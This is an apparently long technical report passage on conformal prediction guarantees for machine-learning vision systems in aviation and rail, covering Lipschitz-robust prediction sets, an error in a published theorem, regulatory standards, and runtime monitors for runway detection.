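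|s(x̃, y) − s(x, y)| ≤ Lε/(4T),

so s(x̃, y) − Lε/(4T) is a valid lower bound. The allowance is the same for every image and label, so the engineer can simply add it to q̂.

Suppose L = 1, T = 0.1 and ε = 0.03, and calibration gave q̂ = 0.60. The allowance is 0.03/0.4 = 0.075, which raises the threshold to 0.675. A classifier scores a signal as follows (numbers invented):

| Label | Score | Lowest possible original score | Ordinary set | Robust set |
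|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.30 | 0.225 | Yes | Yes |
| Yellow | 0.65 | 0.575 | No | Yes |
| Green | 0.90 | 0.825 | No | No |

Yellow enters the robust set because its score on the original image could have been below 0.60.

Adding Lε to the raw output before applying the sigmoid tightens the bound without any trade-off, because the sigmoid is steepest only at its midpoint. This raises green's lowest possible score from 0.825 to 0.87. In effect, it lowers the cut-off on the network's raw outputs by Lε, and T and b no longer affect which labels are in the set.

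### Set sizes and computing time

The table gives the team's results for a coverage target of 90%. "Smoothing" is the method from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, with 1,024 noisy copies per image.

| Data and method | Labels per set | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03, Lipschitz | 1.89 | 92.8% | 10 s per run |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03, smoothing | 2.30 | 94.6% | 2,615 s per run |
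| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03, verification | Out of memory | – | – |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.02, Lipschitz | 111 | 97.4% | 0.012 s per image |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.02, smoothing | 1,000 | 100% | 7.9 s per image |

Coverage exceeds 90% because the sets must allow for the worst possible change. On CIFAR-10, all three methods used the same Lipschitz network, and the Lipschitz bound gave the smallest sets in less than a hundredth of the time smoothing took. The team also reports smaller sets than the competing methods on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

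The ImageNet comparison is less fair to smoothing. Massena and colleagues ran smoothing on a ResNet-50 with standard training, although Gendler and colleagues had found that networks not trained on noise often give large sets. They also used the recommended noise level without tuning it, and acknowledge that tuning could help. The smoothing test used only 500 images, but this does not explain the gap, since the Lipschitz method averaged 118.5 labels on a sample of the same size. Smoothing returned all 1,000 labels, which gives the user no information. A list of 111 rules out 89% of them, but is still too long for most uses.

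The form of the score also affected the size of the sets. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the usual LAC score, which uses the softmax function, gave robust sets of 2.38 labels on average, against 1.72 for the sigmoid version. Softmax makes each label's probability depend on all the outputs, so the bound has to allow for every output moving in the worst direction at once. For ordinary sets on a ResNet-50, softmax gave slightly smaller sets, with 1.09 labels against 1.14.

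The Lipschitz bound can also protect against changes to the calibration data. In another CIFAR-10 test, the team allowed for changes of up to 0.25 to any 50 of the 4,750 calibration images. The average prediction set grew only from 2.07 to 2.19 labels.

### The cost in accuracy

Massena and colleagues give the accuracy of only one Lipschitz network, which classified 72.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. Its prediction sets averaged 2.07 labels even without any allowance for attacks, nearly twice the ResNet-50's average. The table apparently describes a different network, whose robust sets were smaller, so it is unclear how much accuracy was lost to obtain the main results.

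Newer designs have narrowed the gap. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson's *LipNeXt* (2026) lists earlier Lipschitz networks with 72–82% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their own network reached 85.0%, and a larger version trained with extra computer-generated images reached 92.7%. On ImageNet, their best network reached 57.0% with two billion parameters, whereas good ordinary networks exceed 85%. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues point out in *LiST* that the limit on L determines the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A looser limit allows a more accurate network but requires a larger allowance for the same ε.

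The method would also require retraining most existing networks to get a useful Lipschitz bound, whereas conformal prediction appeals to French companies partly because it needs no retraining. Attention layers, which DETR and many other recent networks use, have no Lipschitz constant in their standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks. The DEEL experiments cover only classification, so they don't show how much larger the boxes around signals or runways would become.

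An assessor would also have to check that the software computes L correctly. A common algorithm approaches L from below, so stopping it early underestimates L and makes the allowance too small. Brau and colleagues describe a robustness checker for another Lipschitz network that certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits. Some of those certificates were wrong, because damaging changes within the certified distance existed for more than 1.58% of the digits.

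### Auditing ordinary sets

An engineer who needs small sets can keep the ordinary ones and measure how far an attack could reduce their coverage. For this audit, Massena and colleagues take a separate set of m independent, labelled images and count two things at a given ε:

- the images whose true label stays in the set after any permitted change, because s + Lε/(4T) ≤ q̂
- the images whose true label could be in the set after some permitted change, because s − Lε/(4T) ≤ q̂

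In the signal example, a true label with a score of 0.50 is safe, while one with a score of 0.58 could drop out of the prediction set. Coverage under any attack lies between the two shares, apart from chance variation in the evaluation sample, which binomial confidence limits account for.

The result holds for all values of ε at once, so nobody has to guess the size of an attack beforehand. Because the share of safe labels can only fall as ε grows, the proof needs to control the error at no more than m − 1 values of ε, chosen so that the true share changes by at most 1/m between neighbouring values. It adapts an argument from the 2020 work on braking distances, which had to hold for every possible shift.

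Suppose 4,400 of 5,000 evaluation images (88%) are safe at some ε, and the audit is allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. The guaranteed coverage is then about 85%. If the engineer had chosen that one ε in advance, it would have been about 86%, so covering every ε lowers the guaranteed coverage by only about one percentage point. The main theorem omits a correction of 1/m that appears in the detailed proofs. With m = 5,000 images the correction is 0.02 percentage points, but an assessor should still use the version that includes it.

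On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz networks gave less pessimistic limits than formal verification did on networks suited to it.

#### An error in an earlier theorem

Gendler and colleagues had already proposed a lower limit on ordinary coverage under attack, calculated from the calibration scores alone. The engineer subtracts the largest possible change in the score from the threshold and finds the error level that corresponds to the reduced threshold. Massena and colleagues found a mistake in the proof.

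Suppose coverage under the worst attack, averaged over calibration sets, is 75%. With 19 calibration images, one sample might have 15 scores below the reduced threshold, giving a claimed lower limit of 15/20, or 75%. Another might have 17, giving 85%, which is too high. The theorem's proof relies on a result that holds only for levels fixed beforehand, but this level varies with the calibration data. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* repeats the mistake.

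With the 5,000 calibration images that Gendler and colleagues used on CIFAR, the resulting error is probably below one percentage point in most cases. The main theorem about enlarged sets is unaffected. But the faulty version appeared at a leading conference and a later paper repeated it, so publication alone is weak evidence that a theorem is sound enough to use in a safety case.

### What pixel distance leaves out

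The changes in the DEEL experiments are extremely small, much smaller than everyday changes to an image. In a standard image file, a distance of 0.02 allows a change of one step in at most 26 of the 150,528 colour values of a typical ImageNet input (224 × 224 pixels).

| Change to a 224 × 224 image | Pixel distance |
|---|---|
| Limit in the DEEL test on ImageNet | 0.02 |
| Limit used by Gendler and colleagues on ImageNet | 0.25 |
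| Whole image brighter by one step in 255 | 1.5 |
| One pixel changes from black to white | 1.7 |
| Whole image brighter by a tenth of the full scale | 39 |

A single faulty pixel is therefore far outside the guarantee, although it would usually do no harm. Fog, a dirty lens or a new camera changes nearly every pixel, or some of them a lot. Making ε large enough to cover such changes is not practical with current networks. At a distance of 1, the best ImageNet network in the *LipNeXt* study could guarantee a correct and stable answer for only 22.4% of images.

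Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how much a scene has changed. Moving the camera slightly can alter thousands of pixels around sharp edges while the runway looks the same to a pilot. Changing a distant signal from green to red alters only a few pixels but changes the correct answer.

Gendler and colleagues warn that their guarantee requires the unaltered images to be exchangeable with the calibration images and the alteration to have a known limit. The Lipschitz method has the same two requirements. If an aircraft approaches a type of runway missing from the calibration data, the unaltered image already breaks exchangeability, so the robust coverage guarantee does not apply, even with ε = 0. The network may then give the same wrong answer for every image within ε.

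## What can a certifier conclude from a conformal guarantee?

A certifier can conclude that one system fails at no more than a stated average rate in the conditions its developers sampled. Several parts of that conclusion depend on engineering records rather than mathematics. The runway detector from the Airbus study is a good example because other groups have gathered different kinds of safety evidence for the same landing function.

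### A claim that an applicant could defend

Zouzou and colleagues guarantee that the enlarged box contains the true box with a probability of at least 1 − α. A company seeking approval would have to add that this guarantee covers only runways matched to a detection, that the probability is an average over calibration sets, and that the images were a mixture of real and synthetic ones.

Suppose the company wants a stronger claim for this first stage, which finds the runway and crops the image to it. With invented figures, the claim could read:

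> For detector version 4.2, with its software, confidence threshold and 14-pixel margin frozen, the enlarged box fails to contain the whole runway in at most 10% of images. Images with no box count as failures. The 10% is an average over images picked at random, one per approach, from approaches in clear daylight, inside the defined landing cone, to the runways on the attached list. We set the margin using 999 approaches sampled independently in the same way. The procedure we used has at most a 5% chance of producing a system that fails on more than 10% of images.

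The engineer scores each calibration image by the largest of the four shortfalls of the detector's most confident box. An image with no box gets an infinite score. The binomial rule described earlier sets the margin at the 915th smallest of the 999 scores, so the margin is finite as long as at most 84 images have no box. Missed runways are easy to include here because each image has only one runway.

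### Checking the claim part by part

The detector has to stay fixed after calibration, and checksums and build records can show that it has. These records also have to cover the hardware, because an onboard processor may store the network's weights with fewer digits than the computer used for calibration, which can move the sides of a box. It is safest to calibrate on the software and processor that will be used in flight. If the developer retrains the network, the detector has to be recalibrated before the claim applies again.

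The sampling plan needs closer inspection because the theorem assumes that it was sound. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used the same LARD images as the Airbus team and found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 synthetic training images (64%) were inside the landing cone they had specified. The image records give the aircraft's position and angles but not the weather, so the researchers could not use them to check the requirement for clear conditions. If a company calibrated on all such images, its guarantee would hold on average over conditions that differ from the specified ones.

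Dario and colleagues also kept all training and validation images of a runway in the same set, because images of one runway are so alike. The example claim avoids this difficulty because it covers only the runways on a list, from which the engineers sample at random. A claim about other runways would need a sample of runways, as a claim about new railway lines needs a sample of lines.

Whether the claim describes the right kind of failure depends on the next stage of the system. A box as large as the image would satisfy the claim but be useless as a crop, so the applicant also needs a requirement on the crop's size, with its own evidence. The theorem holds for any error level α, so someone must justify the chosen level by showing how often the rest of the system can tolerate a bad crop. Zouzou and colleagues used 30% in their experiment and did not derive it from a landing requirement.

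An assessor can check the 5% by sorting the 999 scores and recomputing one binomial probability. Finding out how many versions of the detector the team calibrated is harder. If the team calibrated five and submitted the one with the smallest margin, the chance that this version misses its target could be as high as 5 × 5%, or 25%. Calibrating each version with a 1% chance of falling short would bring that upper limit back to 5%. The assessor therefore needs a record of all the versions, preferably one that the team started before calibration.

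The guarantee holds only if the operator keeps to daylight, the cone and the listed runways, and if the mix of approaches stays similar to the mix in the sample. Even then, 10% is an average failure rate over the whole cone, which in the study by Dario and colleagues runs from 3 nautical miles down to about 150 metres from the runway. The failures could be concentrated in the last few hundred metres, where the crew has the least time to react. If that part of the approach matters most, the applicant should calibrate separately for it.

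### What regulators ask about uncertainty

Aviation authorities are still writing their rules for machine learning. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes existing standards such as DO-178, which covers aircraft software, as insufficient for systems built from data instead of requirements.

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas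 of aviation. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August on a new version of its technical guidance, which extends to operations with no human present.

In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists questions that an authority could ask an applicant. A conformal guarantee helps answer some of them.

| Question (paraphrased) | What a conformal guarantee contributes |
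|---|---|
| Does the model reach the required performance? | A bound on its average error rate in the sampled conditions |
| Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge cases? | Only those in the sample, and rare ones need their own calibration |
| How did the developers select and label the data? | Nothing, because the guarantee assumes that they did it properly |
| How does the evidence connect to the safety assessment? | An error rate, which somebody must convert into failures per flight hour |
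| Who remains responsible, and can people realistically do their part? | Nothing |
| How will the operator notice drift or unexpected behaviour? | Little, unless true answers arrive during operation |

The paper does not prescribe conformal prediction or any other statistical method for answering these questions. An earlier EASA report, *CoDANN II*, written jointly with the company Daedalean, includes in its safety assessment chapter a section on estimating and validating uncertainty.

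EASA's September paper also suggests that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. This position would help a team using PUNCC. PUNCC is a statistical library, not an AI tool, but the same reasoning would apply to a constant margin that an assessor has recomputed.

The main industry standard is also unfinished. Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on ARP6983/ED-324, which covers how to develop and assure aircraft systems that contain machine learning. Its two chairs come from Airbus and Thales, both DEEL partners. The committee invited public comments on a draft in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At that time, SAE International (2025) was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed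 it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027, so applicants may have to wait for worked examples even after the standard appears.

In 2024, the German standards body DIN issued DIN SPEC 92005, which deals specifically with uncertainty quantification in machine learning. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) cites it among the frameworks that a landing system may have to satisfy.

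Road and rail standards start from hazards. ISO 21448 covers driving functions that work as designed but still perform badly, such as a camera system dazzled by the sun, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. For railway signalling, EN 50129 requires a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its use. A conformal result could be one piece of evidence in such an argument.

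No certified product is known to rest on a conformal guarantee.

### Where the guarantee fits in a safety case

The most direct use is to set the margin between one stage and the next. In the Airbus test, the additive margins for YOLOv5 averaged 11.8 pixels on the left, 5.8 at the top, 8.9 on the right and 8.5 at the bottom. The designers of the second stage, which locates the runway's corners, can train and test their network on crops with that much extra background. The safety analysis can then combine the two stages:

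P(wrong corners) ≤ P(bad crop) + P(wrong corners from a good crop).

If the detector produces a bad crop in at most 10% of images, and a good crop leads to wrong corners in at most 2%, the two stages together fail in at most 12%. This holds however the failures are related. But the 2% has to be measured on crops that the real detector produced, because a test on perfectly centred crops would measure a different system.

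Conformal margins can also help a team choose between detectors, because they compare the detectors on what the next stage needs. On synthetic validation images, YOLOv5 had the better average precision when close overlap was required, at 97.1% against 94.1% for YOLOv6. On the mixed test images, however, YOLOv6 needed the smaller additive margins. These results do not strictly contradict each other, since the images differ, but average precision on the validation images would have been a poor guide to the margins on the test images. YOLOv6 also needs almost three times as much computation per image, which matters on board. Zouzou and colleagues judged YOLOv5 with additive margins the best compromise overall.

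A third use is to trigger a fallback, such as handing control to the pilot when the system is too uncertain. This requires prediction sets that grow with the difficulty of the image, which constant margins cannot provide. Andéol and colleagues therefore suggest feeding other uncertainty estimates into the conformal step, so that boxes with high uncertainty grow a lot and those with low uncertainty hardly change.

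The guarantee may not hold for the images that remain after a fallback. If the system keeps 80% of images and all the failures are among them, an overall error rate of 10% becomes 0.10/0.80, or 12.5%, on the images it keeps. To get 10% on those images, the engineer can fix the acceptance rule, then calibrate only on images that pass it.

Other parts of the safety case need different evidence. The guarantee covers the frequency of failures but not their severity. It also does not rule out design faults, such as the probable programming error in the SeqCRC experiments, so code review and conventional software testing remain necessary. The landing function also depends on the camera, the runway database, the flight controls and the crew, so a guarantee about one network's bounding boxes cannot establish that the whole function is safe.

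### Checking each image against geometry

Valentin and colleagues, from Stanford and an Airbus research unit, work on the stage after the crop. Their network locates the runway's four corners and estimates how uncertain each position is. They then adapt receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals.

1. The network gives a position and a standard deviation for each coordinate of each corner.
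2. The program finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
3. From that position, it calculates where the corners of the real runway should appear in the image.
4. It divides each gap between predicted and calculated coordinates by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. A large total means that no aircraft position explains the corners well, so the system rejects the image.

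The four corners supply eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation take six numbers to describe. If the errors follow the predicted bell curves and are independent, the total has a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom (after a correction for the fitting), and

P(total > t) = e^(−t/2).

A threshold of 13.8 therefore gives one false alarm per 1,000 images.

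The team's best network had an average error of half a pixel. To test the check, the team used a smaller network and imitated a real mistake in which that network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The totals for the altered predictions were clearly separate from those for normal predictions. This is good evidence that the check can detect one kind of fault, but the team did not test a range of others.

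Unlike the conformal bound, the check examines each image in flight without needing the true answer, but it relies on stronger assumptions. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20%. Without that correction, errors 20% larger than predicted would raise the false alarms from 1 to about 8 per 1,000 images. The team also divided its images at random, so the same runways probably appear in both training and validation, and the calibration could be worse at a new airport. The printed algorithm also mistakenly compares the threshold with a probability density instead of a cumulative probability, so it would reject the images that fit best.

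The check also misses some faults because, with only two degrees of freedom left over, many combinations of corner errors look exactly like a different aircraft position. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes less effective as the corner errors become more correlated, and cannot detect a fault at all if they are perfectly correlated.

Conformal prediction could strengthen this design at two points. The team simulated the first stage by cropping every image to contain the whole runway. A real detector will sometimes fail to do that, and the conformal guarantee limits how often. An engineer could also set the rejection threshold by calibration instead of relying on the bell curve. If the images are exchangeable, using the largest total from 999 normal images as the threshold keeps the average false alarm rate to at most 1 in 1,000. This calibration would not measure the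 share of real faults that the check catches.

### Monitoring the conditions and the network

Dario and colleagues, from Thales and research laboratories in France and Brazil, combined three monitors around a runway detector:

- The operating-domain monitor uses position and attitude data to check that the aircraft is inside the landing cone.
- The image monitor rejects images whose brightness, colour saturation, edges or level of detail are unusual compared with the training images.
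- The model monitor records the range of the network's internal values during correct detections and rejects values outside it.

They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. They counted a prediction as wrong if the detector missed the runway, drew an extra box, or drew a box whose IoU with the true box was below 0.7. The last column of the table follows from the team's published figures.

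| Monitors | Images rejected | Accepted with an error (share of all images) | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 20.5% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| Image | 19.1% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Model | 10.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| Operating domain and model | 27.7% | 12.7% | 17.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 10.5% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors cut the share of images on which an error got through from 20.2% to 10.5%, but mostly by rejecting many images, including 39% of those the detector had handled correctly. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have cut it to 12.0%. Among the images the system accepted, the error rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Dario and colleagues conclude that so many false alarms make the monitors unsuitable for critical systems at present.

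The image monitor was more useful when the team degraded the pictures. With medium defocus blur, the network was wrong on 42% of images, and the monitor rejected every image. It did much worse with a frosted-glass effect. At medium strength, the network was wrong on 39% of images, but the monitor rejected only 19% of all images and let through errors on 33%. A certifier would need results for each condition the aircraft might meet.

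Dario and colleagues class conformal prediction as a model monitor that discards outputs with too much uncertainty, and cite the railway and runway studies as examples. The classification suits methods whose prediction sets vary with the difficulty of the image, but not those two studies, which enlarge every box by a fixed rule and discard nothing. The experiment used a different model monitor, so it offers no evidence on how well a conformal one would work.

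The operating-domain monitor complements the conformal claim best, even though it barely reduced the error rate among accepted images. The claim applies only inside the landing cone, and the monitor can enforce that limit with simple rules that engineers can verify by conventional means. It would need further sensors or reports to enforce the limits on weather. If the final system includes any of these monitors, engineers should calibrate on images that pass them, as with a fallback.

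Some errors could pass all of these checks. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways of the same size, and the detector draws its box around the wrong one. The four corners fit a runway of the right shape, so the integrity check finds no inconsistency and calculates a position off to one side by the distance between the runways. The aircraft is inside the landing cone, the image looks normal, and the network's internal values may resemble those of a correct detection. The error is among the 10% that the conformal claim allows. To catch it, the system would have to compare the position from the camera with one from an independent source, such as satellite navigation.
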